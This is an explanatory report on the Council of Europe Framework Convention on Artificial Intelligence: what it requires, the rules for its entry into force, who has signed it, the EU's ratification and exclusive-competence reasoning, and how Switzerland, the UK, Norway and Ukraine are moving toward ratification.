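# Ratification and entry into force of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI

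## What the Convention is and what brings it into force

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the Convention") is a treaty whose parties undertake to keep activities involving AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its full title also names those three aims, and it is number 225 in the Council of Europe Treaty Series (CETS No. 225). When it opened for signature, the Council of Europe described it as the first legally binding international treaty with this aim. It does not bind anyone yet, because too few of its signatories have ratified it.

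The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg. Its 46 members are the "member states" in the treaty text. It is separate from the European Union (EU), though all 27 EU states belong to it. Its members' governments make its decisions in the Committee of Ministers. Its Secretary General is the depositary of its treaties, the official who receives and records signatures, ratifications and declarations.

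Preparatory work on the Convention began in 2019 in an ad hoc committee, and its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, negotiated the text. All 46 Council of Europe member states took part, along with the EU and 11 non-member states. Seven of the 11 were from the Americas (Canada, the United States, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay and Argentina), and the others were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius, where seven member states, Israel, the United States and the EU signed it that day.

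### What the Convention requires

The treaty text, published in English and French (Council of Europe, 2024), consists mostly of general duties. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures that protect human rights and democratic processes where AI is in use, and that provide for transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. The words "or maintain" are important because they let the Convention apply each party's existing commitments to AI. The Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) notes that a party may meet its obligations with laws it already has, and that no provision is intended to create new human rights.

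These duties apply in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. In the Explanatory Report, "public authority" covers bodies from the supranational to the municipal level. If a city hires a company to run an AI system that helps decide who receives social benefits, the Convention covers the company's work as it would the city's own. Where such a system could significantly affect human rights, the party must ensure that the system is documented, that the people affected can get enough information to contest a decision, and that they can complain to a competent authority. The party must also have measures to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. An independent domestic body must oversee compliance. The Convention creates no international court, and parties settle disputes by negotiation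 or other peaceful means.

Article 3(1)(b) requires every party to address the risks that AI activities by companies acting on their own account pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but lets it choose how. A party may apply Chapters II to VI of the Convention, the same obligations that bind its public authorities, or take "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice to the Secretary General when it signs or ratifies, and may amend the declaration later. According to the Explanatory Report, a party that chooses "other appropriate measures" need not pass new legislation and may rely on administrative or even voluntary measures. The legal scholar Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treaty's handling of public and private actors to its negotiation within the Council of Europe.

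Three signatories had made such a declaration by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. The EU will apply them through its AI Act, the 2024 regulation on AI systems, to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. Ukraine opted for other appropriate measures. The remaining 18 signatories can wait until they ratify to make their declarations, so it is still largely unknown how far the Convention will apply to the private sector.

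The Convention does not cover matters of national defence. A party also need not apply it to AI activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect the party's democratic institutions. Ordinary police work is covered unless national security is at stake. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, except where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

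### From signature to entry into force

A signatory becomes a party to the Convention in two steps. It first signs, which formally shows that it intends to join but does not yet bind it to the Convention's terms. It then ratifies, consenting to those terms by depositing an instrument with the Secretary General. Some legal systems call this second step "acceptance" or "approval", with the same effect.

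Accession is a way of joining without having signed. Under Article 31, only states outside the Council of Europe that took no part in the drafting can accede, and only after the Convention has entered into force, so accessions cannot count toward the threshold. Six of the 11 non-member negotiators (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru) have not signed but still can, and their ratifications would count.

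Article 30(3) requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts toward the five because the rule refers to "signatories" rather than states, but it doesn't count toward the three because the EU is not a member state. The Convention now needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. If Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay all ratified, the Convention would have six ratifications but still not be in force.

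Once a ratification completes both counts, three months must pass, and the Convention then enters into force on the first day of the following month. If the last required ratification came on 15 December 2026, the three months would end on 15 March 2027 and the Convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. Any other day in December would give the same result. A ratification deposited on 1 January 2027 would push the date to 1 May. The wait is therefore between three and four months.

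On that date the Convention would begin to bind every signatory whose ratification had counted towards the threshold, including the EU, regardless of when each had deposited its ratification. For a signatory that ratifies later, the start date is calculated in the same way from its own deposit.

### Who has signed and ratified

By Overheid.nl's record of 23 October 2026, 15 member states, five non-member states and the EU had signed. Only the EU had ratified.

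| Signatory | Signature | Ratification |
|---|---|---|
| **Member states of the Council of Europe** | | |
| Andorra | 5 September 2024 | none |
| Georgia | 5 September 2024 | none |
| Iceland | 5 September 2024 | none |
| Moldova | 5 September 2024 | none |
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | none |
| San Marino | 5 September 2024 | none |
| United Kingdom | 5 September 2024 | none |
| Montenegro | 5 November 2024 | none |
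| Liechtenstein | 27 February 2025 | none |
| Switzerland | 27 March 2025 | none |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | none |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 9 December 2025 | none |
| Armenia | 27 January 2026 | none |
| North Macedonia | 8 May 2026 | none |
| Albania | 15 June 2026 | none |
| **Non-member states** | | |
| Israel | 5 September 2024 | none |
| United States | 5 September 2024 | none |
| Canada | 11 February 2025 | none |
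| Japan | 11 February 2025 | none |
| Uruguay | 2 September 2025 | none |
| **International organisation** | | |
| European Union | 5 September 2024 | 15 May 2026 |

No EU state is on the list, because only the EU has the power to conclude this treaty for its members. The EU ratified it in Chișinău during a session of the Committee of Ministers (Council of Europe, 2026). When Albania signed a month later, the Council of Europe (2026) also put the total at 21 signatories.

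The Dutch database is a secondary record, but a good one, since the depositary has to notify every member state of each signature and ratification. The change log at Overheid.nl shows that acts entered the database between four days and a month after they took place, so a ratification from October could be missing. That is unlikely, because on 2 December 2026 the Council of Europe's treaty website showed several new signatures of other treaties, including some from 3 November, and nothing on the Convention, though its front page shows only a selection of recent acts.

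Published accounts give different dates for Montenegro's signature. The date in the table, 5 November 2024, has the best support. The Council of Europe (2024) announced the signature in a release that day, and the Government of Montenegro's *Montenegro and the Council of Europe share vision of promoting human rights* (2024), posted that afternoon, gives the same date.

Werner (2024) made a more serious error about entry into force. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, Werner reported that the Convention would enter into force on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova, among others. None of the four had ratified it, and France has not signed it.

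Signatures have continued at a modest pace. Wahl (2025), in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, counted 16 countries and the EU as signatories one year after the Convention opened for signature. Four more member states have signed since then. However, ratifications are scarce, and further signatures cannot replace them.

### What waits, and what already runs

Several parts of the Convention can start only once it is in force. The most important is the Conference of the Parties, which will be made up of representatives of the parties. It will follow how parties carry out their obligations, recommend interpretations, consider amendments and help to settle disputes. Its recommendations will not be legally binding, but according to the Explanatory Report, parties are expected to take them into account in good faith. The Secretary General will convene the Conference when necessary, and must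 convene it if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers requests a meeting. Parties from outside the Council of Europe will have to contribute to its costs.

The Conference has 12 months from entry into force to adopt its rules of procedure. It must do so by consensus, so a sustained objection from a single party can block them. The rules will govern the format of parties' reports. Each party must submit its first report within two years of becoming a party, covering what it has done about both public authorities and private actors, and then report periodically. In the example above, with entry into force on 1 April 2027, the rules would be due by 1 April 2028 and the first reports by 1 April 2029. Early ratifiers would therefore have a say in the reporting system, which would already be in place when later signatories ratify.

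Countries that took no part in the drafting, such as Brazil, India or South Korea, can join only by invitation from the Committee of Ministers, which cannot invite them until the Convention is in force. For now, this limits the "potentially global reach" that the Secretary General spoke of in Vilnius. Each invitation requires a two-thirds majority in the Committee and the prior consent of all existing parties, so any party can block it.

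Related work on HUDERIA has not had to wait for the Convention to enter into force. HUDERIA is a method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. The Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology on 26 February 2025 and a first set of supporting materials on 25 February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA methodology for risk and impact assessment* records the launch of a HUDERIA Academy and Platform on 16 June 2025.

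The method has four elements. First, an organisation examines the system's purpose, design and place of use for factors that make harm more likely. It estimates how serious and how likely each possible harm is, how many people it would affect and whether it could be reversed, and uses these estimates to decide how much further work the system needs. Second, it consults people the system may affect, and third, it carries out a fuller assessment. Fourth, it draws up a plan to reduce the harms and provide remedies, which it revisits as conditions change. Organisations may reorder these elements or use only some of them.

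Public bodies and companies can use the HUDERIA method today, whether or not their government has signed the Convention. But the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) states that the guidance has no legal effect and is not an aid to interpreting the Convention. A government that adopts HUDERIA takes on none of the Convention's duties by doing so, and parties to the Convention will remain free to use another method.

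### How long earlier treaties took

Two older Council of Europe treaties give a rough idea of how long entry into force can take. The Convention on Cybercrime had nearly the same threshold, five ratifications with at least three from member states. It opened for signature on 23 November 2001 and entered into force on 1 July 2004, a little over two years and seven months later. The Oviedo Convention, on human rights and biomedicine, also needed five ratifications, but four had to come from member states. It opened for signature on 4 April 1997 and entered into force on 1 December 1999, almost two years and eight months later.

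The Convention on Cybercrime and the Oviedo Convention used the same three-month formula as Article 30(3), which puts their decisive ratifications in March 2004 and August 1999 respectively, each about 28 months after the treaty opened for signature. The same interval for the AI Convention ends in early January 2027. Entry into force on 1 April 2027 would make it slightly faster than either predecessor from opening to entry into force, and 1 May would put it between the two.

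So the Convention is not yet late by this standard, but it very probably will be. To keep pace, it would need four ratifications by the end of January 2027, and it received only one in the first 27 months. However, two treaties are too few to establish a norm, and neither is much evidence of how governments weigh a treaty on AI. EU states could also each join the two older treaties and count toward the required number of ratifications, whereas the EU's single ratification of this Convention covers all 27 member states.

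## The European Union's ratification and who can still complete the count

The EU ratified the Convention a little over 20 months after signing it. The legal argument it relied on in the process also excluded its 27 member states from the count of ratifications needed for entry into force, so its ratification has brought the Convention less close to that point than the EU's size might suggest.

### From Vilnius to Chișinău

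Three EU institutions took part in the procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiates treaties and proposes decisions on them. The Council of the EU, where member governments vote, takes those decisions and is a separate body from the Council of Europe. The European Parliament can give or refuse consent to a treaty of this kind but cannot amend it.

The Council of the EU authorised the Commission to negotiate in November 2022. On 26 June 2024, ten weeks before the signing ceremony in Vilnius, the Commission proposed that the EU sign the convention (*Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2024). In July, most EU states said the timetable was very tight, according to the Finnish Government's *Statsrådets skrivelse till riksdagen om Europarådets ramkonvention om artificiell intelligens* (2024), a memorandum to Finland's parliament. The Council of the EU adopted Decision 2024/2218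 on 28 August, and the EU signed eight days later.

Ratification took longer. The European Commission proposed it on 3 June 2025 in a second document, *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), COM(2025) 265, and the Council of the EU asked Parliament for its consent that July. Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees handled the file jointly and backed consent on 27 January 2026 by 77 votes to 19, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026). The full Parliament consented on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote. The Council of the EU adopted the final act, *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), on 21 April. The EU ratified on 15 May in Chișinău, two days after the decision appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

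Almost all the opposition in Parliament came from the right of the chamber. HowTheyVote.eu, a site that compiles Parliament's voting records, lists 56 votes against from Patriots for Europe and 25 from Europe of Sovereign Nations, with none in favour from either group. Among the European Conservatives and Reformists, 63 members abstained, 11 voted against and three voted in favour. The other nine votes against came from members without a group. Nobody in the centre-right, Socialist, liberal or Green groups voted against or abstained.

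The voting record doesn't include the opponents' reasons, and the committees' report has no minority statement. The opponents may have disliked the Convention itself or the idea of the EU joining it in place of its member states, and the figures fit either explanation.

José Cepeda and Paulo Cunha, the two members who led the file through committee, argued that ratification would anchor the AI Act in a binding international framework and encourage other signatories to move toward the EU's approach. They treated the Convention as a baseline that EU law already exceeds. For example, the AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk systems, which the Convention does not explicitly require. On this view, ratification would change little within the EU and matter mainly for its influence elsewhere.

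### Why only the EU can join

The argument for keeping EU states from joining the convention individually starts from Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which gives the EU exclusive competence, the sole power to act, over an international agreement if concluding it "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The concern is that an EU state could otherwise make international commitments that conflict with rules it shares with the other 26.

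The European Commission cites four rulings and opinions of the EU's Court of Justice, issued between 2014 and 2017, for the test that a treaty may have that effect if EU law already covers its field to a large extent. Under this test, EU law need not cover the field completely or actually conflict with the treaty.

The Commission then compares the Convention with the AI Act. Both take their definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, cover public bodies and private companies, and exclude national security, military uses and much research. The AI Act has more detailed versions of the Convention's duties on transparency, record-keeping, risk assessment and complaints, and it largely replaces national rules on selling and using AI systems with common ones. The Council of the EU adds other laws to the comparison, including those on data protection,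 discrimination, online platforms and defective products. It concludes that "only the Union should become a party". EU law calls this an "EU-only" agreement, rather than a "mixed" one that the EU and its member states join together.

The argument relies mostly on the comparison with the AI Act, which is also the easiest part to question. The AI Act regulates a market and applies its heaviest duties only to systems it classes as high-risk, while the Convention covers any public-sector use of AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whatever its risk class. This gap probably does not defeat the argument, because the test requires only coverage to a large extent and the other EU laws fill part of the gap.

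During the negotiations, Finland's government disagreed and regarded the Convention as a mixed agreement, with some provisions falling to the EU and others to its member states. It asked the Commission and the Council of the EU's legal service to analyse how powers were divided between the EU and its member states, and raised national security in particular. It was still willing to accept an EU-only agreement if most member states supported one, partly because this would let the EU sign on time in Vilnius. Finland could not have blocked the decision alone, since the Council of the EU decides such matters by qualified majority.

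The final decision leaves national security to the EU states and requires the Commission to take no position on it in the Conference of the Parties. This prevents the Commission from speaking for governments on security. However, it is not obvious who inside the EU would be accountable for meeting the duty to keep even exempt security activities within international law, since the governments that run those activities will not be parties.

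To avoid setting a precedent, the Council of the EU also wants each future treaty on AI, and any amendment to this one, to get a fresh assessment of who has the power to act.

Only EU law prevents EU states from joining the Convention. The Convention is open to all 46 member states of the Council of Europe, and Article 27 requires parties that belong to the EU to apply EU law in their dealings with one another on matters the Convention covers, so the negotiators evidently allowed for EU states joining.

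### Where the missing ratifications can come from

Four more ratifications are needed, and at least three must come from Council of Europe member states. EU countries cannot join on their own, so those three must come from the 19 member states outside the EU.

Fifteen of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU have signed, but Overheid.nl listed no ratification by any of them in October 2026. The other four, Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye, must sign before they can ratify. The fourth ratification could come from another of the 19 or from a non-member state that took part in the negotiations, such as Japan or Canada.

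The EU-only route has therefore made the threshold harder to reach. If EU states had been free to join, any three of 46 member states could have met the requirement. Now it takes three of 19, or one in five of those that have already signed. An EU government that wants the Convention in force can do little more than encourage others to ratify. The route did allow the EU to commit itself for all its territory without waiting for 27 national procedures. But under a mixed agreement, the three quickest EU states could have met the member-state requirement by ratifying individually.

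### The EU's claim to 27 votes

Because the EU is joining as a single party, it could end up with only one vote in the Conference of the Parties, the same as Andorra or San Marino. The Conference's rules of procedure will determine how votes are allocated, and the EU will seek 27, one for each of its member states. The Commission's original plan for signing did not include this aim. According to the Finnish Government, it was added to the text during talks among the EU states in 2024.

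If the Convention entered into force with the minimum of five parties, and the other four had one vote each, the EU's claim would give it 27 of 31 votes. If all 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU and all 11 non-member negotiators joined, it would still have 27 of 57, just under half. Other parties have an obvious reason to resist this. The Conference must adopt its rules by consensus, so any party, including the EU, can withhold its agreement.

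If the EU does not get its 27 votes, the Commission "should propose" empowering the EU states to join alongside the EU. Article 2(1) TFEU allows the EU to authorise its states to act in a field that otherwise belongs to it alone. Parties that had refused the EU 27 votes could then face as many as 27 additional parties, presumably with a vote each. Refusal might gain them very little, which makes the fallback a useful bargaining tool for the EU.

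It would be slow to carry out, however, because the Council of the EU would have to agree to the Commission's proposal and each state would then need to complete its own procedure. The decision uses the word "accede", but accession is not open to Council of Europe member states, so EU states would have to sign and ratify.

More importantly, the fallback could add many parties later but comes too late to help complete the count. The Conference will settle its rules only after entry into force, so the three required member states would already have ratified by the time the EU knew whether it had its 27 votes. In principle, the EU could empower its states sooner, since Article 2(1) TFEU does not require it to wait, and their ratifications would then count toward the three. But that would reverse the position that only the EU should be a party, and the decision provides for such a step only if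 the talks on votes fail.

If the EU obtains the 27 votes, the Commission will cast them on its behalf. The Council of the EU is to take part in preparing every position, and each EU state may send one representative as part of the EU's delegation.

### Carrying out the Convention through the AI Act

Under Article 3 of the decision, the EU will implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The EU plans no separate legislation. Its declaration on private actors also relies on the AI Act and adds that other EU laws may contribute.

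A company that sells software for screening job applicants in the EU must document the system and manage its risks under the AI Act, which treats such software as high-risk. An applicant who suspects discrimination would rely on EU equality and data protection law. The Convention adds no direct duty for the company and no new claim for the applicant. The European Parliament regards the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment as a direct reflection of the Convention's emphasis on assessing risks in advance. Public authorities and providers of public services must carry out this assessment before they use certain high-risk systems.

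This arrangement ties the EU's performance under the Convention to the AI Act, which the EU has since amended. In 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", to simplify the Act. The two parliamentary committees that had handled the Convention approved their version on 18 March 2026, one week after Parliament consented to ratification. The vote was 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. Negotiators from the institutions reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, eight days before the ceremony in Chișinău, and Parliament passed it on 16 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the EU completed the adoption on 29 June, as its *Abstimmungsergebnis* (2026) shows.

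Of the package's changes, the postponement of the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems matters most for the Convention. These obligations include many of the detailed duties on which the Commission based its comparison of the two texts. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the package also removes overlapping safety rules for machinery and bans "nudifying" tools and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. Unlike the delay, the bans support the Convention's aims, since it asks parties to consider whether some uses of AI call for prohibition.

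Postponing the high-risk rules does not reduce the EU's obligations under the Convention, because a party cannot use its own legislation to justify failing to perform a treaty. If the Convention enters into force before those rules apply, the EU will have to rely more heavily on its data protection, equality and product laws, and on the parts of the AI Act that already apply. It is uncertain whether these would be enough. The postponement weakens the exclusive-competence argument less, because the common rules remain law even while their application is delayed.

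*Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026) contains recommendations on the package as first proposed from committees of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's state governments. According to the document, the Commission presented the package as a way to make the AI Act easier to apply and to cut bureaucracy while keeping the Act's protection of fundamental rights. The labour and social affairs committee wanted an assessment of the package's effects on those rights. It opposed the delay because systems that may discriminate could stay in use for longer without full regulation. It also objected to ending compulsory registration for systems whose providers conclude that they are not high-risk after all, since registration limits the providers' freedom to decide this for themselves.

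Other committees disagreed. The committees for EU affairs and the economy supported linking the high-risk deadlines to the availability of technical standards, and the interior committee welcomed the end of compulsory registration because it would help the security authorities. None of them discussed the Convention, but the weaker or later the AI Act's duties are, the more the EU will need other laws to show that it is keeping its commitments under the Convention. The EU's first report to the Conference of the Parties will have to account for the AI Act as amended.

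## How far the signatory states have got

Each remaining ratification requires a national procedure, which in most signatory states involves parliament. A parliamentary vote does not count as ratification until the government deposits its instrument of ratification, and the Convention sets no deadline for the deposit.

The Swiss and British governments have both said publicly how they plan to implement the Convention. Switzerland has decided to ratify it but wants to change its laws first, which will take years. The United Kingdom expects to rely mostly on existing law but has given no date.

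### Switzerland: legislation first

Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, decided on 12 February 2025 to ratify the Convention and amend Swiss law accordingly (Swiss government, *AI regulation*, 2025). Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, signed the Convention in Strasbourg six weeks later.

The Swiss government had three options, according to a guide for public administrations from the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH). It could have adjusted individual laws and left each specialist office in charge of its own field. It could ratify the Convention, with either heavier duties for the state than for private actors or similar duties for both. Or it could ratify and also model Swiss law on the EU's AI Act, which might have made it easier for Swiss companies to sell in the EU but would have meant dense regulation at home.

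Switzerland's Federal Council chose to ratify without copying the AI Act. Where the Convention requires legal changes, the government wants to make them sector by sector, for example in health or transport law. It accepts general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The business federation economiesuisse welcomed the decision in February 2025, arguing that many Swiss laws are already fit for AI and need only selective amendments.

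The Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) has given the most detailed answer on how many changes Swiss law needs to implement the Convention. It prepared fact sheets on nine topics for a working session on 27 October 2025, published as *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025). They compare the Convention with current Swiss law and find gaps in several places.

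Swiss data protection law already requires companies and federal bodies to assess the impact of data processing that poses a high risk to people's personality rights or fundamental rights. But the organisation itself decides whether the risk is high, and the law sets no direct penalty for skipping the assessment. If the federal data protection commissioner learns of a case, the commissioner can order an assessment under threat of a fine of up to 250,000 francs. If a high risk remains after the assessment, the organisation is supposed to consult the commissioner, but a private company may consult its own data protection adviser instead, so private companies very rarely consult the commissioner.

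The Bundesamt für Justiz considers that even a careful assessment of this kind would not satisfy the Convention. It covers only systems that process personal data, and it does not necessarily cover every right at stake. The main omission is protection against discrimination, especially in the private sector. For example, if a police force used AI to choose which streets to patrol, working only from crime totals for each street, the existing duty would not apply because the system would process no personal data. The patrols could still fall unfairly on one community. Lawmakers have to design an assessment that is precise enough to prevent harm, light enough for organisations to use, and compatible with the one those organisations already carry out.

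Whether to ban any uses of AI is a more political question, which the Convention leaves to each party. The Swiss constitution already prohibits the state from interfering with fundamental rights without a legal basis or violating the core of a right. According to the fact sheets, an explicit ban on a government use of AI would therefore be largely symbolic, and parliament could repeal it at any time unless it were in the constitution. Those limits do not apply to companies, so a private-sector ban on emotion recognition or social scoring, for example, would need new legislation. The Federal Office of Justice took no position on whether Switzerland should adopt one.

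Switzerland has to legislate on supervision whatever it decides about bans. The data protection commissioner, the financial market regulator, the communications office and various cantonal bodies each oversee some uses of AI, but no authority covers the whole Convention, and some lack the independence it requires. Parliament could create a federal AI authority or widen the mandates of existing bodies. Widening mandates would avoid setting up a new institution but could split responsibility among several bodies, which would then need rules for working together.

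The rules on transparency are also patchy. The federal administration must publish the source code of software it develops, with exceptions, but source code explains little about how a machine-learning system reaches its results. A federal network lists the administration's AI projects, but offices report them voluntarily.

Ratification is still possible, and the Convention gives parties a lot of freedom in how they close such gaps. But economiesuisse's "selective repairs" will probably have to include some fairly substantial ones. The supervision gap in particular looks hard to close with guidelines or changes to a single sector's law.

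### The Swiss timetable

The Swiss government originally planned to have a bill ready for consultation by the end of 2026, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*. In a Swiss consultation, anyone, including cantons, political parties and associations, can comment on a draft law before the government sends it to parliament. *Artificial Intelligence*, an official overview published by the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) and dated 28 October 2026, now puts the consultation in spring 2027. The draft will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment.

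So the consultation has not opened, although BFH calls it "ongoing" and advises administrations to follow it. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) also gives spring 2027 as the date for the binding part of the rules.

A delay of a few months matters less than the steps that follow the consultation. If the consultation opened in March 2027 and lasted the usual minimum of three months, the government would still have to evaluate the responses, revise the draft and submit it to both chambers of parliament for approval. Because the Convention requires changes to federal law, opponents could then demand a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. Even with little resistance, all of this would be hard to complete before late 2028, and 2029 seems more likely. Switzerland will probably not be among the first three member states to ratify unless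 the others are also very slow.

In the meantime the government is promoting measures that need no legislation. In February 2026 Rösti chaired a meeting on them at which representatives of the media and energy industries presented ideas for self-regulation. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), a press release on the meeting, justifies the measures partly by saying that legislation usually takes several years. By October, OFCOM had produced a survey of AI regulation across the federal administration and a guide that helps associations and companies write their own codes of conduct. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) describes the voluntary commitments as a complement to the binding rules. These commitments may well improve practice sooner than a statute could, but according to the Federal Office of Justice, how much legal weight to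 give such codes is a question for the draft law.

### What Swiss politicians are arguing about

Most of the recent political dispute concerns the next international agreement on AI. Switzerland will host a global AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. On 8 July 2026, Swiss minister Rösti said he wanted international governance of AI to stay "minimal" (Swissinfo, *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026). By early October, members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, from every parliamentary group were pressing the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit (Schurter, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, 2026).

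Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories went further with a motion. It would have instructed the government to use the summit to start work on a legally binding agreement to control severe risks from the most capable AI models. The Federal Council opposed the motion but shared some of its aims, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (13 November 2026).

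The government still plans to ratify the Convention, and the agreement de Ventura proposed would be a separate treaty with a different purpose, so this should not be counted as opposition to ratification. But the two debates will be hard to keep apart, because the summit falls around the time the consultation is due. Nearly 30 of the 246 members of parliament have already formed a cross-party AI group, with support from the software company Salesforce and the user association SwissAI. *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (Inside IT, 2026) reports that they chose the timing with both the consultation and the summit in mind. Dominik Blunschy, the group's president, wants good conditions for innovation and clear limits "where they are necessary", which leaves plenty of room for disagreement over the draft.

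### The United Kingdom: no date

British law lets Parliament object to a treaty but does not require it to vote in favour. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government lays the treaty before both Houses with an explanatory memorandum and must normally wait 21 sitting days before ratifying. That takes about five or six weeks when Parliament is sitting regularly, and longer over a recess.

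If neither House votes against ratification during that time, the government may go ahead. If only the House of Lords objects, the government can still ratify after explaining why it thinks it should. If the House of Commons objects, the government has to give its reasons and wait another 21 sitting days, during which the Commons can object again, so in principle the Commons can block ratification indefinitely. In the United Kingdom, a treaty does not change domestic law by itself, so governments normally put any necessary legislation in place before they ratify.

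Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who also advises the law firm DLA Piper on AI policy, has twice asked the government when it will ratify the Convention. In a debate on superintelligence on 3 February 2026, he pointed to the Convention's "binding duties" and its more specific obligations on risk management, transparency, accountability and remedies. Lord Leong, answering for the government, mentioned its work with the G7, the United Nations and the Council of Europe but gave no date (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

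Baroness Lloyd of Effra said in a written answer on 9 March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026), that the government "will implement" the Convention in a proportionate and innovation-friendly way, through the existing human rights framework and sector-led regulation. When Clement-Jones asked again on 23 June, he also asked what the government would do to implement the Convention, and quoted its earlier statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" after ratification. The minister replied that the Convention is flexible, creates no new human rights obligations and leaves the form of implementation largely to each state. The transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives no date and lists no planned changes.

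The British government has a reasonable case that existing law covers much of what the Convention requires. People can enforce their rights in British courts under the Human Rights Act 1998, and Lloyd argued that the courts have interpreted those rights flexibly as technology changed. The Convention's Explanatory Report allows parties to rely on existing law. British law is also closer to compliance than Swiss law in some respects. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination by private employers and service providers, and British data protection law allows fines for skipping a required impact assessment.

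A treaty can, however, impose new duties on a government without creating new rights for individuals. A person refused a benefit may already have the right to challenge the decision in court. The Convention's duties on documentation and information are meant to make that challenge effective. The Human Rights Act sets out no such duties for AI systems, and it binds public authorities rather than ordinary companies. British data protection law fills part of the gap but, like the Swiss law, doesn't apply when a system uses no personal data.

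Which side is right probably depends on how much the United Kingdom can achieve through guidance and existing regulators. The Convention's wording is loose enough that these might be enough, particularly for private companies, where a party can choose "other appropriate measures". The government's remark about enhancing existing laws suggests that it expected to make at least some changes.

If existing law is enough, as the government argues, the delay is harder to explain, because the government could lay the Convention before Parliament and be in a position to ratify a couple of months later. That makes the United Kingdom one of the few signatories for which a fast ratification is easy to imagine, though its ministers' answers in 2026 give little sign of one.

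### Norway and Ukraine

Norway chose to apply the Convention's own obligations to private companies, while Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures"; both made their choice when they signed.

If a private bank used AI to decide who gets a loan, and the system could significantly affect human rights, Norway would have to ensure that the bank documents the system and that rejected applicants can get the information they need to contest the result. Ukraine would still have to address the risks, but it could do so with guidance or a voluntary code for banks. It could also adopt rules as strict as Norway's, since its declaration sets no upper limit.

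In a second declaration, also recorded by Overheid.nl, Ukraine said it would not apply the Convention in areas under Russian occupation until it had regained full control of its borders and restored its constitutional order there. Without this declaration, Ukraine might appear responsible for AI systems used in places where it cannot enforce its laws.

The declarations show how each government, when it signed, meant to carry out the Convention. They do not show that either is close to ratifying, and the difference between them does not affect the count. Norway's constitution requires parliament's consent to treaties of special importance and to any treaty that needs new legislation. Ukraine ratifies human rights treaties by passing a law, which the president must sign.

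Norway's stricter choice may also be less demanding than it looks. Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), through which it adopts much of the EU's single-market law. If it applies the AI Act this way, it could carry out many of the Convention's duties concerning companies as the EU plans to. The same would be true of Iceland and Liechtenstein, the other two EEA members outside the EU. All three have signed the Convention, and their ratifications would be enough to meet the requirement for three Council of Europe member states.

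### The other signatories

Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, San Marino and the United Kingdom have already had more time since signing than the EU needed to ratify. The comparison is slightly unfair to the smallest of them, which have few officials to spare for a new treaty, though they also have fewer public bodies to bring into compliance. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania have had less than a year, so their failure to ratify so far is weak evidence of their intentions.

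Seven of the signatories (Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine) are candidates for EU membership, and will have to bring their laws into line with the AI Act before they can join. A candidate might ratify the Convention early to show its commitment, since it must do much of the legislative work anyway, or it might wait until its AI law is ready.

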